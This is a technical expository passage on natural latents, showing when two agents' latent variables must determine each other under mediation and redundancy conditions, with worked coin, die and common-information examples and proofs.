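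We can check this with the bag. Suppose both agents use the kind of coin as their latent, again with two batches of five flips. The bound on H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) is 0.086 bits. The true value is zero if the two latents are the same variable, and about 0.012 bits if they are independent given the ten flips. In the worst case, they differ as often as the two models allow, which is 0.18% of the time, and the value is 0.019 bits. The latents can rarely differ because the ten flips nearly always determine which kind of coin it is.

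Each mediation condition only has to hold within one agent's model. In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 post, one reader assumed that the observables must "actually" be independent given the latent, in long-run frequencies. The theorem requires only that they be independent given Bob's latent in Bob's model.

### What a fraction of a bit means

The rule used earlier to turn bits into a chance of guessing wrongly is the Hellman–Raviv bound, named after Martin Hellman and Josef Raviv:

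P(best guess is wrong) ≤ ½ H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ)

To see why, suppose Bob's latent has the value λ, and let p be the probability of the most likely value of Alice's latent given λ. Guessing that value is wrong with probability 1 − p. If p is at least ½, the entropy of Alice's latent given λ is at least that of a coin with bias p. A coin's entropy is concave in p and equals 2(1 − p) at p = ½ and p = 1, so it is at least 2(1 − p) between those points. If p is below ½, every value has probability at most p, so the entropy is at least −log₂ p, which is more than 2(1 − p). Averaging over the values of Bob's latent gives the bound.

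With 0.12 bits of remaining uncertainty, the error reaches its maximum of 6% if Bob's latent determines Alice's 88% of the time and leaves two equally likely values the other 12%.

If the latent has many possible values, a low average uncertainty can include cases much worse than a coin toss. Suppose Alice's latent can take about a million values, which is 20 bits. Bob's latent could determine it 99.4% of the time and give no information about it in the remaining 0.6%, and the average uncertainty would still be only 0.12 bits. The theorem is therefore of little help if those rare cases are the ones that matter.

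A small bound can also be uninformative when a concept describes a rare event. A latent that is "yes" 1% of the time and "no" otherwise has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, so a bound of 0.12 bits would hold even if Bob's latent contained no information about it. Someone who always guessed "no" would be right 99% of the time without having learned anything about the concept. It therefore makes sense to compare the bound with the latent's entropy as well as with zero.

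A small conditional entropy implies a small chance of error, but the reverse doesn't hold. If a guess at a 20-bit latent is wrong only 1% of the time, but nothing is known about the true value in those cases, the wrong guesses add about 0.2 bits to the conditional entropy. Not knowing whether the guess is right adds another 0.08 bits.

### More than two observables

Strong and weak redundancy are the same condition for two observables, but not for more. A bicycle's colour is strongly redundant if every patch of the photograph shows it, and weakly redundant if you can still work it out with any single patch hidden.

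Under strong redundancy, any two observables are enough for the proof, so adding more doesn't weaken the result. One observable is not enough. With only X₁, a constant would count as a mediator and a copy of X₁ would count as a redund, but a constant doesn't determine X₁. When a reader of the September 2025 post suggested that one would do, since mediation is trivial for a single observable, Wentworth and Lorell replied that the proof needs two branches.

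Under weak redundancy, the error can grow with the number of observables. Suppose that Λ is an exact mediator over X₁, …, Xₙ, and that any n − 1 of the observables determine Λ′ to within ε bits. Someone who knows Λ then looks at the observables one at a time. Learning Xⱼ removes this much uncertainty about Λ′:

I(Λ′;Xⱼ | Λ, earlier observables) ≤ I(Λ′;Xⱼ | Λ, all the other observables) ≤ ε

The first inequality holds because Xⱼ is independent of the later observables given Λ and the earlier ones. The second holds because the other n − 1 observables already leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ′. After n − 1 such steps, at most ε bits remain, so

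H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ nε

If mediation is only approximate, its contribution can grow too, to as much as n − 1 times the mediation error.

No proof can avoid this growth in general. Take n independent machines, each with a small chance of a fault, and let δ be the entropy of each machine's state. A constant is an exact mediator because the machines are independent. Let Λ′ be the complete list of faults. Knowing the states of any n − 1 machines leaves δ bits of uncertainty about the list, but knowing the constant leaves nδ. With a thousand machines, the list could be almost perfectly redundant by the weak definition and still contain a lot of information that the mediator lacks.

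### A thousand rolls of a die

A die of unknown bias shows why the choice of observables matters. Suppose someone rolls it 1,000 times and treats each roll as an observable. The rolls are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. It isn't strongly redundant, because a single roll gives very little information about it. But any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000, so the bias (rounded to a reasonable precision) is weakly redundant.

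If the rounding leaves a redundancy error of 0.1 bits whichever roll is missing, the weak bound is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits, which is useless. If we instead group the same rolls into two observables, the first 500 and the last 500, each estimate uses half as much data and is less precise by a factor of about √2. Each redundancy error therefore rises to roughly 0.14 bits, and the bound is their sum, about 0.28 bits, which is fairly good.

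Coarser rounding puts fewer estimates near a boundary, which reduces the redundancy error, but it also leaves more of the dependence between the two blocks unexplained. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proves more generally that, among the best latents of each size, those with higher entropy have a lower mediation error and higher redundancy errors.

Wentworth and Lorell showed in a December 2023 post that the exact average frequencies of the faces over the 1,000 rolls fail both conditions, even though they nearly equal the bias. Anyone who knows the exact averages and 999 of the rolls can work out the last roll by seeing which face is one short. Mediation fails because the rolls are therefore not independent given the averages. Redundancy also fails, because the last roll can still change the exact averages, so the other 999 don't determine them.

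The errors are large even with two blocks. A simpler example replaces the die with a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and uses two runs of 500 flips. The table's values come from a normal approximation. Its last column measures redundancy by how much information the second run adds about the latent once the first is known, I(Λ;X₂|X₁), because the exact bias has no finite entropy.

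| Latent | Dependence left between the runs (bits) | Information about the latent that the other run adds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.4 | 0 |
| The exact bias | 0 | 0.5 |
| The exact number of heads in all 1,000 flips | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Conditioning on the exact number of heads makes the runs more dependent than they were before, because the number of heads in one run then determines the number in the other. The problem comes from the final digits of the average, which contain a lot of information about individual flips, whereas the final digits of the true bias contain almost none. Wentworth and Lorell say that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this difference. Rounding the average coarsely enough to discard those digits largely solves the problem.

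The 2026 post *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* shows that the 0.5-bit error in the middle row hardly changes however long the runs are. A second run of equal length doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimated bias and so gives half a bit of information. By the same argument, a six-sided die has an error of about 2.5 bits, because its bias has five free parameters.

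Longer blocks therefore don't reduce the errors to zero, but the errors become small relative to the information the runs share, which grows by about one bit each time the coin's runs become four times as long. Two agents with approximate natural latents over the runs will agree on the leading digits of the bias and may disagree on the last digit or so that the data support.

The error does approach zero for the bag of coins, because the bag holds only two kinds of coin. So a concept with a few well-separated values, unlike a continuous quantity, can have a nearly perfect natural latent.

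### Two older measures of common information

In the 1970s, information theorists asked a similar question about what two correlated variables have in common. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, another 2026 post, connects two of their answers to natural latents.

In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner answered with the largest variable that can be computed with certainty from either observable alone. In this report's terms, it is the largest exact redund, and its entropy is the Gács–Körner common information. We can find it by drawing a line between a value of X₁ and a value of X₂ whenever the two can occur together. An exact redund must have the same value at both ends of every line, so it can reveal at most which connected group of values the pair belongs to.

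Aaron Wyner took the opposite approach in 1975 and looked for the simplest variable that explains all the dependence. Wyner common information is the smallest value of I(X₁,X₂;Λ) among exact mediators Λ. Braun, Jain and colleagues note in *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank* (2016) that researchers have since revived it as a lower bound on the logarithm of a matrix's nonnegative rank. For a table of joint probabilities, this rank is the smallest number of values that an exact mediator can have.

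Mutual information always lies between the two measures:

Gács–Körner ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ Wyner

An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. In the earlier table of people picking numbers from {1, 2} or {3, 4}, each is 1 bit, and both definitions pick out the block label. For two flips of a coin from the bag, the values are 0, 0.320 and 0.742 bits. The first is zero because the only redund over two flips is a constant. In this example, the kind of coin is Wyner's simplest mediator, and it contains more than twice as much information about the flips as the flips share.

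The gap between Wyner's measure and mutual information also sets a minimum for the redundancy errors. The post on exact prices derives an identity that holds for any latent and any distribution:

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

The left side is the total redundancy error, defined as in the last column of the coin table. For an exact mediator, the final term is zero, so the total is at least the Wyner common information minus the mutual information. For the two flips from the bag, this lower bound is 0.422 bits, or 0.211 per flip.

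Allowing some mediation error helps only up to a point. For two Gaussian variables with correlation close to 1, the post shows that every latent has at least one error of about 0.2 bits or more. Measuring redundancy errors as conditional entropies can only make them larger, so the same minimum applies to the errors in the uniqueness bounds. The post also says that every shared concept in a noisy world has a minimum error set by the amount of noise. That is true in a weak sense, but the bag with long batches shows that this minimum can be negligible when the distribution isn't Gaussian.

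The Gács–Körner measure is very sensitive to noise. If X₂ is a perfect copy of a fair coin toss X₁, all three measures are 1 bit. Suppose that 1% of the time a fresh toss replaces the copy. Every combination of values becomes possible, so the Gács–Körner common information drops to zero, while the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits. The approximate conditions are much less sensitive to this change. A copy of X₁ is still an exact mediator, and its redundancy error given X₂ is just 0.045 bits.

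Kleinman, Achille and colleagues have also tried to make the Gács–Körner idea usable with real data. In *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, they generalize the original measure to one that a program can estimate from samples.

### Uniqueness without a natural latent

Part of the uniqueness result doesn't depend on redundancy. A mediator is minimal if every other mediator over the same observables determines it, at least approximately. Two minimal mediators must then determine each other, because each is a mediator and the other is minimal. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* gives this argument, and the same one for redunds that determine every other redund.

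With two observables, this adds nothing for mediators. A copy of X₁ is always a mediator, and so is a copy of X₂, so a minimal mediator must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. That makes it a redund and hence a natural latent. The two flips from the bag have no natural latent, so they have no minimal mediator.

With three observables, it does add something. Let a, b and c be independent fair coin tosses, and let

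X₁ = (a, b), X₂ = (b, c), X₃ = (c, a)

Any mediator over all three observables also mediates between each pair. X₁ and X₂ each determine b, so by Theorem 1 the mediator must determine b. The same argument for the other two pairs shows that it must also determine a and c. The triple (a, b, c) is also a mediator, because knowing it leaves nothing about the observables uncertain. Since every mediator determines the triple, it is minimal, and any other minimal mediator is the same variable with its values relabeled. The triple is weakly redundant because any two observables determine it, but it isn't a natural latent under strong redundancy because no single observable does.

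The definition of a minimal mediator is hard to use in a search, because it refers to every possible rival. The same post shows that looking for the mediator with the least entropy is enough if a minimal mediator exists. Let Y be a minimal mediator, which every other mediator determines to within ε bits, and let Z be a mediator with the least entropy. Then H(Y|Z) ≤ ε and H(Z) ≤ H(Y), so

H(Z|Y) = H(Z) − H(Y) + H(Y|Z) ≤ ε

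Any mediator determines Y to within ε bits, and Y determines Z to within another ε, so Z is minimal to within 2ε. This argument requires that a minimal mediator exists. For the two flips from the bag, a search for the lowest-entropy mediator will still return one, but another agent's mediator need not determine it.

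## When can one agent guarantee a translation into any other agent's model?

Theorem 2 ("Guaranteed Translatability") in Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper gives the exact condition under which Alice can be sure that any other agent's mediator determines hers.

The theorem has two assumptions. Alice and Bob assign the same joint distribution to X₁ and X₂, and Alice's latent Λᴬ is a mediator between them. The following two statements are then equivalent:

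- Every mediator Λᴮ that Bob could use determines Λᴬ.
- Λᴬ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂.

The first statement is a guarantee because of the word "every". Alice commits to her latent first, and Bob's can then be any variable that explains the dependence between the observables, however odd it is or however much irrelevant information it contains. Every such variable must determine Alice's latent, so it isn't enough that the one Bob actually uses happens to do so.

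### The proof in both directions

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a redund. By Theorem 1, every mediator determines every redund, so Bob's latent, which is a mediator, determines Alice's. This is the minimality property again.

For the converse, suppose that every mediator determines Alice's latent, Λᴬ. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ is a mediator because I(X₁;X₂|X₁) = 0, so it determines Λᴬ. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ determines Λᴬ by the same argument. Each observable alone therefore determines Λᴬ, which is the redundancy condition. Λᴬ is also a mediator by assumption, so it is natural.

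The two substitutions rule out superfluous information in Alice's latent. For example, a temperature reading combined with an unrelated die roll mediates between two chunks of gas, but if Bob's latent is the state of one chunk, it contains no information about the roll.

The October 2024 post made the same argument about a spreadsheet with any number of columns. There, Bob's latent is all the columns except one. This is always a mediator, since only one column is left to vary, so every set of all but one column must determine Alice's latent, which is only weak redundancy. With three or more observables, every mediator can determine Alice's latent without that latent being strongly redundant. In the earlier example with three coin tosses, where X₁ = (a, b), X₂ = (b, c) and X₃ = (c, a), every mediator determines the triple (a, b, c), but no single observable does.

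The September 2025 theorem avoids this by requiring only that the latents mediate between some pair of observables, each of which can be a large group of measurements. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a post that reproves Theorem 1 with entropies, states the theorem for any two disjoint groups of variables.

### Is it fair to let Bob copy an observable?

Copying X₁ looks like cheating. Bob's "hidden" variable is in plain sight, and it does nothing to explain why X₁ and X₂ are related.

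A model in which Bob's latent is a copy of X₁ is quite ordinary. Bob takes X₁ as given and predicts X₂ from it, much as a forecaster predicts tomorrow's weather from today's. His latent can also be a summary of X₁ that keeps only what helps him predict X₂, because given that summary, the rest of X₁ doesn't improve the prediction. For two batches of coin flips, the number of heads in the first batch is enough. If this summary determines Alice's latent, then so does X₁, and the proof still works. It needs one Bob who predicts X₂ from a summary of X₁ and another who predicts X₁ from a summary of X₂, and both are plausible.

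Alice may still know enough about Bob to rule out one of the mediators. The necessity half of the theorem can then fail, but the sufficiency half still holds, because a guarantee that covers every mediator also covers any subset of them.

Suppose X₁ is the result of a fair coin toss, and X₂ is a witness's note that gives the correct result half the time and is otherwise blank. Alice's latent is the result of the toss. It is a mediator but not a natural latent, because the note leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about it. If Bob uses the note as his latent, he has the same uncertainty about Alice's latent.

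Now suppose Alice knows that Bob's latent has only two possible values. One value must allow the toss and the note to both be heads, and one must allow them to both be tails. These must be different values. The toss and the note are independent given Bob's latent, so a single value that allowed both outcomes would also allow a note that contradicts the toss. For the same reason, the first value rules out tails on the toss and the second rules out heads. Bob's latent is therefore the result of the toss with different labels. Alice can guarantee a perfect translation into Bob's model under this restriction, even though her latent isn't natural.

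Restricting Bob to simple explanations doesn't always help Alice. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* shows that the simplest exact mediator (in Wyner's sense) between a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time is a hidden fair bit. Each observable copies this hidden bit with an independent error rate of about 5%. If both agents use a hidden bit of this kind, and the two hidden bits are related only through the observables, Bob's bit leaves about 0.31 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

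Wentworth and Lorell claim that natural latents are the most general solution only "absent further constraints", and the witness example shows that this qualification matters. Alice needs a natural latent if she knows nothing about how Bob's model works, but if she knows something about it, a weaker condition may be enough.

### Why Alice's latent has to be a mediator

If Alice's latent weren't assumed to be a mediator, it could be a constant. The guarantee would hold, because every mediator determines a constant, but a constant explains none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂. A reader raised this counterexample in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's post to show that the guarantee doesn't imply that Alice's latent is a mediator.

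A less trivial example is whether the temperature of a gas is above 50°C. Every mediator between two chunks of the gas determines this, but it isn't a natural latent either. The X₁ and X₂ substitutions don't require Λᴬ to be a mediator. Combined with Theorem 1, they prove that every mediator determines a latent exactly when the latent is a redund. Mediation is a separate requirement, which ensures that Alice's latent contains enough to be a full explanation.

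Any redund is guaranteed to translate, but only natural latents are guaranteed to translate and also explain all the dependence between the observables. It is therefore misleading to say that only natural latents are guaranteed to translate without adding that qualification.

Readers of the post also noticed that the paper's diagram of Theorem 2 omits two conditions, although the text is correct. The diagram leaves out the premise that Alice's latent is a mediator, and it shows only one Bob, while the theorem requires that every Bob's mediator determine Alice's latent. Taken literally, the diagram implies that Alice's latent is natural whenever a single Bob's mediator determines it.

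The constant is a counterexample to that claim, and restoring only the first premise wouldn't fix the claim. Suppose Alice and Bob both use the same variable, the kind of coin, to explain two flips from the bag. Both latents are exact mediators and Bob's determines Alice's, but neither is natural. The substitutions don't prove anything here because Bob isn't using X₁ or X₂. One reader posted a corrected diagram that includes both missing pieces.

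### How the errors carry over

When the conditions hold only approximately, the earlier bound still applies. Given Bob's latent, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent is at most Bob's mediation error plus twice Alice's redundancy error. The bound doesn't depend on Alice's mediation error.

Conversely, suppose Alice can guarantee that no exact mediator leaves more than δ bits of uncertainty about her latent. Since X₁ and X₂ are exact mediators, H(Λᴬ|X₁) and H(Λᴬ|X₂) are both at most δ, so her redundancy error is also at most δ.

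The two results together determine how good her guarantee is to within a factor of two. Let r₁ and r₂ be her redundancy errors for the two observables, and let W be the most uncertainty that any exact mediator could leave about her latent. Then

max(r₁, r₂) ≤ W ≤ r₁ + r₂

Alice can calculate both limits from her own model. If she uses the kind of coin to explain two batches of five flips, W is between 0.043 and 0.086 bits. In the witness example, the toss has redundancy errors of 0 and 0.5 bits, so W is exactly 0.5 bits.

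For some distributions, she can't give a good guarantee. For two single flips from the bag, the previous section's lower bound on redundancy errors means that W is at least 0.211 bits whichever exact mediator she chooses. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* similarly shows that for two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, any exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for at least one of the variables. This bound is 0.42 bits at ρ = 0.8 and approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1.

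Alice can lower this limit by explaining less. At a correlation of 0.8, the variables share 0.74 bits of information. If she leaves 0.05 of those bits unexplained, the minimum redundancy error falls from 0.42 to 0.26 bits. (The post's measure of redundancy error never exceeds the conditional entropy, so these figures are limits on what Alice could promise and she may not be able to reach them.)

At its extreme, this strategy produces the constant again, which explains nothing even though it translates perfectly. A small translation error is therefore of little use unless Alice's mediation error is also small.

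### One-way and two-way translation

Theorem 2 guarantees a translation in one direction only, because Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's lacks.

In the example where two people pick their numbers from {1, 2} or {3, 4}, Alice's latent is the block label, "low" or "high", which is 1 bit. Bob's latent is the first person's exact number, X₁, together with the results of 20 unrelated coin tosses, for a total of 22 bits. It is an exact mediator because it includes all of X₁. Bob's latent determines the block label, but someone who knows only the label still has 21 bits of uncertainty about Bob's latent.

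If Bob's latent were also natural, each latent would determine the other, so the two would differ only in their labels. The table lists the exact cases.

| Alice's latent | Bob's latent | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator only | Mediator only | No guarantee in either direction |
| Redund only | Mediator only | Bob's determines Alice's |
| Natural | Mediator only | Bob's determines Alice's |
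| Natural | Redund only | Alice's determines Bob's |
| Natural | Natural | Each determines the other |

The one-way result assumes much less about Bob's model than the two-way result does. Alice can check from her own model that her latent is natural, and then needs to know only that Bob agrees with her predictions and has a full explanation for them. To establish a two-way translation, she would also need to know that Bob's latent can be inferred from each observable, which she can't check without knowing something about the latent's contents. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, the main attraction of the conditions is that simple facts about the inside of one agent's model imply something about the inside of another's.

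One-way translation is enough for some purposes. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post imagined an AI that observes X₁ and X₂ while a human does not. If the AI's latent is a mediator and the human's is a redund, the human could in principle work out the value of their own latent from the AI's.

In the exact case, the translation still works whatever the AI observes, because a function that holds with probability 1 still holds after an update on any outcome with positive probability. In the approximate case, the bound is an average over all possible outcomes, so the translation could be poor after an unusual observation. Wentworth and Lorell agreed with the reader's reasoning but warned that updating on such an observation could also magnify small disagreements between the agents' predictions.

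### When Bob's latent leaves something unexplained

Bob can predict the observables perfectly without a mediator. In the extreme case, he stores a table of all the joint probabilities and has no latent variables. His model then contains no latent variable that Alice's latent could be a function of.

A partial explanation can fail in the same way. Suppose two people keep diaries of the same day. Each records whether it rained and which of two candidates won the local election, along with private matters unrelated to the other diary. Suppose also that the rain and the election are independent fair coin tosses. Alice's latent is the pair of facts, and it is an exact natural latent with 2 bits of entropy.

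Bob's latent is only whether it rained. He still predicts the diaries correctly, because his model has a direct link from the winner named in the first diary to the winner named in the second. His latent therefore has a mediation error of 1 bit, and it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's, the most the bound allows. If Alice's latent were only whether it rained, Bob's would determine it perfectly, but the bound would still be 1 bit. The mediation error measures how much shared information Bob's latent might be missing, but not what that information is about.

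An agent's latent can therefore omit an entire concept even when its mediation error is tiny. Suppose both diaries also record whether there was an earthquake, which has a one in a thousand chance. If Bob models earthquakes with another direct link, his mediation error rises by only 0.011 bits, but his latent contains no information about them.

We could repair Bob's latent by adding whatever his direct links use, such as the winner named in the first diary. The enlarged latent is a mediator, and it determines Alice's latent. But the translation now relies partly on reading an observable, so it doesn't help someone who can see only Bob's hidden variables.

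Extra variables in Bob's model cause less trouble than missing ones. Suppose he tracks both a coin's bias and the total number of heads across two runs of flips. Together these are not a mediator, because conditioning on the total makes the runs dependent again. But the bias alone is a mediator, so it determines any redund over the two runs, and also knowing the total can't increase the uncertainty about that redund. Bob's latents as a whole therefore don't have to mediate between the observables, as long as someone could compute a mediator from them.

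Alice's latent is then a function of all Bob's hidden variables taken together. A translation may have to combine many of them, because her latent need not correspond to any single variable in his model.

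## What happens when the observables do not fix the latent?

Alice can make a natural latent fail the redundancy condition by adding noise to it. Suppose her latent consists of a coin's bias and the result of an unrelated die roll. The flips are still independent given this pair, and the pair predicts them exactly as well as the bias alone. But no number of flips reveals the die roll. Under the entropy definition of redundancy, the roll adds log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits to each redundancy error.

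The original theory, which Wentworth and Lorell published in December 2023, allowed latents like this. It required only that each observable give as much information about the latent as all the observables together. With two observables, the redundancy errors are

s₁ = I(Λ′;X₂|X₁) and s₂ = I(Λ′;X₁|X₂)

Each error measures how much information one observable adds about Λ′ once the other is known. Neither batch of flips contains information about the die roll, so the roll adds nothing to either error.

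It isn't enough for the two observables to be equally informative. Any single flip from the bag of coins is as good a clue to the kind of coin as any other, but a second flip still adds 0.211 bits to what the first reveals.

A stochastic natural latent is a mediator that meets this weaker condition, and a deterministic natural latent is a mediator that meets the entropy condition. Only one term separates the two kinds of redundancy error:

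H(Λ′|X₁) = I(Λ′;X₂|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₁,X₂)

The last term is the uncertainty about the latent that remains when both observables are known. This uncertainty is included in the entropy condition but not in the stochastic condition.

### The Fundamental Theorem

The main result of the December 2023 post is its "Fundamental Theorem", which the March 2025 paper calls "Mediator Bottlenecks Redund". For two observables, it has three premises:

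- X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- X₁ and X₂ each give all the information about Λ′ that they give together.
- Λ and Λ′ are independent given X, the pair of observables.

The conclusion is that Λ mediates between Λ′ and X, which means I(Λ′;X|Λ) = 0. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about the observables from Λ′. They may still be unable to work out the value of Λ′, whereas the later Theorem 1 guarantees that they can.

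If both latents are natural, the theorem applies in both directions, so they contain the same information about X. Wentworth and Lorell give three latents for a long run of coin flips: the bias, the bias with an unrelated die roll, and the bias with the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. All three are stochastic natural latents and make the same predictions about the flips, but the latent with the rainfall does not help predict the die roll.

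The guarantee for translation is weaker in the same way. In the March 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that Alice's latent is a "stochastic function" of Bob's. Bob can use the value of his own latent to draw a random value from P(Λᴬ|Λᴮ), and this value will have the same statistical relationship to the observables as Alice's latent does. If her latent includes a die roll, he in effect rolls his own die. His roll matches hers one time in six, but a mismatch doesn't affect any prediction about the flips.

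### Why the latents must be independent given the observables

The theorem is false without the third premise. For a counterexample, let X₁, X₂ and Λ be independent fair bits, and let Λ′ be the exclusive-or of Λ and X₁, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, because all three bits are independent. Λ′ also meets the stochastic redundancy condition. To someone who doesn't know Λ, Λ′ is a fair coin toss whatever the values of X₁ and X₂, so the observables give no information about it, separately or together. But someone who knows Λ can work out X₁ from Λ′, so Λ′ adds one bit of information about the observables to what Λ provides.

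Neither observable alone accounts for the relationship between the two latents. Given X₁, each latent determines the other, so I(Λ;Λ′|X) is 1 bit instead of zero. The entropy definition of redundancy needs no extra premise to exclude this example, because neither observable determines Λ′.

An approximate version shows how much a violation can cost. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates both the stochastic and the deterministic theorem using mutual information, and in that form the proof is short. Write m for the mediation error I(X₁;X₂|Λ), and d for the dependence between the latents, I(Λ;Λ′|X). The chain rule splits the quantity we want to bound:

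I(Λ′;X|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₂|X₁,Λ)

For the second term, moving Λ from the known variables to the ones that provide information can't lower the total:

I(Λ′;X₂|X₁,Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X₂,Λ|X₁) = s₁ + d

The first term follows the same path as in the proof of Theorem 1:

I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ) = m + I(Λ′;X₁|X₂,Λ) ≤ m + s₂ + d

Together they give

I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ m + s₁ + s₂ + 2d

In the exclusive-or example, m, s₁ and s₂ are all zero and d is 1 bit, so the bound is 2 bits, while the true value is 1 bit. The diagram proof in the March 2025 paper gives a slightly looser bound, twice the sum of the errors on the three premises.

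Independence of the latents given the observables is sufficient for the conclusion but not necessary. If Alice's and Bob's latents both include the same Honolulu rainfall along with the coin's bias, they are dependent given the flips, but the conclusion still holds because the rainfall is independent of the flips.

### Resampling

Alice can make the premise true without knowing anything about Bob's latent. She observes X, computes P(Λᴬ|X), and draws a new value from it using fresh randomness. The new latent has the same joint distribution with X as the old one, so its mediation and redundancy errors are the same. It depends on the rest of the world only through X, so it does not keep any other connection the old one had with Bob's latent.

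In the exclusive-or example, Λ′ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever values the observables take. Resampling replaces it with a new coin toss that is independent of Λ and X₁. The theorem then holds because the new toss contains no information about X that Λ could lack.

Resampling also extends the theorem to other things in the world. In the gas example, Z could be the state of all the gas outside the two chunks. Z may interact with both chunks in any way, as long as the chunks remain independent given Λ. A resampled Λ′ is linked to Z only through the chunks, so Λ mediates between Λ′ and the whole gas.

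However, the guarantee now applies to a new estimate of Alice's latent instead of the original. Suppose the latent is the bias of a coin and the observables are two batches of 1,000 flips. For a roughly fair coin, the flips determine the bias with a standard deviation of about 0.011, and the resampled bias typically differs from the true one by about 0.016. For the gas, the resampled latent is the temperature and pressure as estimated from the two chunks. In both cases, the resampled latent works almost as well as the original if Alice only cares about predicting the observables. If the observables carry little information about some part of her latent, resampling replaces that part with noise.

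### What standard form discards

Wentworth and Lorell also define a "standard form" that removes irrelevant noise from a latent. It replaces each value λ with the distribution over the observables that λ implies:

λ ↦ P(X|Λ = λ)

Two values that imply the same distribution become a single value. When the latent is the coin's bias together with a die roll, the six values that share a bias imply the same distribution over the flips, so they merge and only the bias is left. Statisticians call the result a minimal sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to X and nothing else. In the exclusive-or example, the standard form of each latent is a constant, because learning either latent alone does not change the odds on X₁ or X₂.

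The standard form of an exact natural latent is unique, and we can write it down from the observables alone. By mediation, P(X₁|X₂,Λ) equals P(X₁|Λ). By redundancy, it also equals P(X₁|X₂). The latent must therefore make the same prediction about X₁ as X₂ does, and by the same argument it must make the same prediction about X₂ as X₁ does. Since the observables are independent given Λ, the standard form is the product of those two predictions:

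P(X₁|X₂) × P(X₂|X₁)

Each factor is a distribution over possible values of one observable, given the actual value of the other. Any two exact natural latents have this standard form, so they can differ only in the noise it discards.

In the approximate case, the post describes the standard form as approximately a deterministic function of X. This means that the latent's predictions are close to ones that someone could compute from the observables, but H(Λ|X) need not be small. For example, coin biases of 0.6000 and 0.6001 give nearly identical predictions about 1,000 flips, and no realistic number of flips is enough to distinguish them. Standard form removes the die roll but keeps the bias to full precision, so the two biases are still different values of the latent.

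### When the observables nearly fix both latents

In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell added a result to the post that recovers the stronger conclusion. If two stochastic natural latents are both approximately determined by X, they are approximately isomorphic. Here the post first used a diagram with the same variable at both ends. This kind of diagram later became the definition of a deterministic natural latent.

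In entropies, the result follows from Theorem 1's bound once we split each redundancy error into its two parts, as above:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ m + s₁ + s₂ + 2H(Λ′|X)

The first term is Λ's mediation error, the next two are the stochastic redundancy errors of Λ′, and the last is twice the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given the observables. The reverse bound swaps the two latents. Each direction requires only that X nearly determines the latent being recovered, so the addendum's assumption that X nearly determines both is needed only for a two-way translation. Neither bound requires the latents to be independent given X.

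The table applies the bound to two batches of five flips from the bag of coins. Bob's latent is any exact mediator, and Alice's is either the kind of coin alone or the kind of coin together with an unrelated die roll.

| Bits | Kind of coin | Kind of coin and die roll |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic redundancy error, each batch | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Uncertainty left by all ten flips | 0.003 | 2.588 |
| Bound on uncertainty given Bob's latent | 0.086 | 5.26 |

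The stochastic errors are the same for both latents. Adding the die roll changes only how uncertain the latent is given the flips, but this makes the bound useless.

### Does every stochastic natural latent have a deterministic counterpart?

Alice could drop the die roll without losing anything. If something similar were always possible, every distribution with a stochastic natural latent would also have a deterministic one, and the theorems for deterministic latents would cover both cases.

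This is true in the exact case. Let f₁(X₁) be the entire distribution P(Λ|X₁), and let f₂(X₂) be P(Λ|X₂). Redundancy makes the two equal with probability 1, so their common value is a redund in the strict sense, and Λ determines it by Theorem 1. Given this value, Λ provides no further information about X, so the observables are independent given the value, just as they are given Λ. The common value is therefore a deterministic natural latent. In the earlier table of people picking numbers from {1, 2} or {3, 4}, it is the block label.

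The approximate case is much harder. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell's *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a prize for a proof. A reader there proposed a test case with 32 coins, whose chances of heads rise in equal steps from 0 to 1. Each coin has a five-digit binary label, from 00000 to 11111. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it 200 times, then another 200 times.

The label is an exact mediator, but by a normal approximation, 200 tosses leave roughly 1.7 bits of uncertainty about it, mostly in the last digits. The first digit indicates only whether the coin favours heads, and the tosses leave just 0.09 bits of uncertainty about that. But given only the first digit, nearly 2 bits of dependence remain between the two runs. A proof that drops the later digits has to show that some cutoff always keeps both the uncertainty about the remaining digits and the dependence between the runs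 low.

The best choice of latent can change abruptly as a parameter varies. Another reader looked at two flips of a coin that lands on its favoured side with probability 1 − k (the bag of coins has k = 0.1). Of the obvious candidates, the kind of coin has the smallest maximum error when k is below about 0.08, and a constant does better from there up to 0.5. At the crossover, both have a maximum error of about 0.40 bits, twice the kind of coin's stochastic error of 0.20 bits. The reader couldn't find a construction that switched between them at the right point.

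The replacement may also look quite different from the original. Suppose two instruments read a hidden fair bit, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.44. This example, with different labels, was another test case in the bounty discussion.

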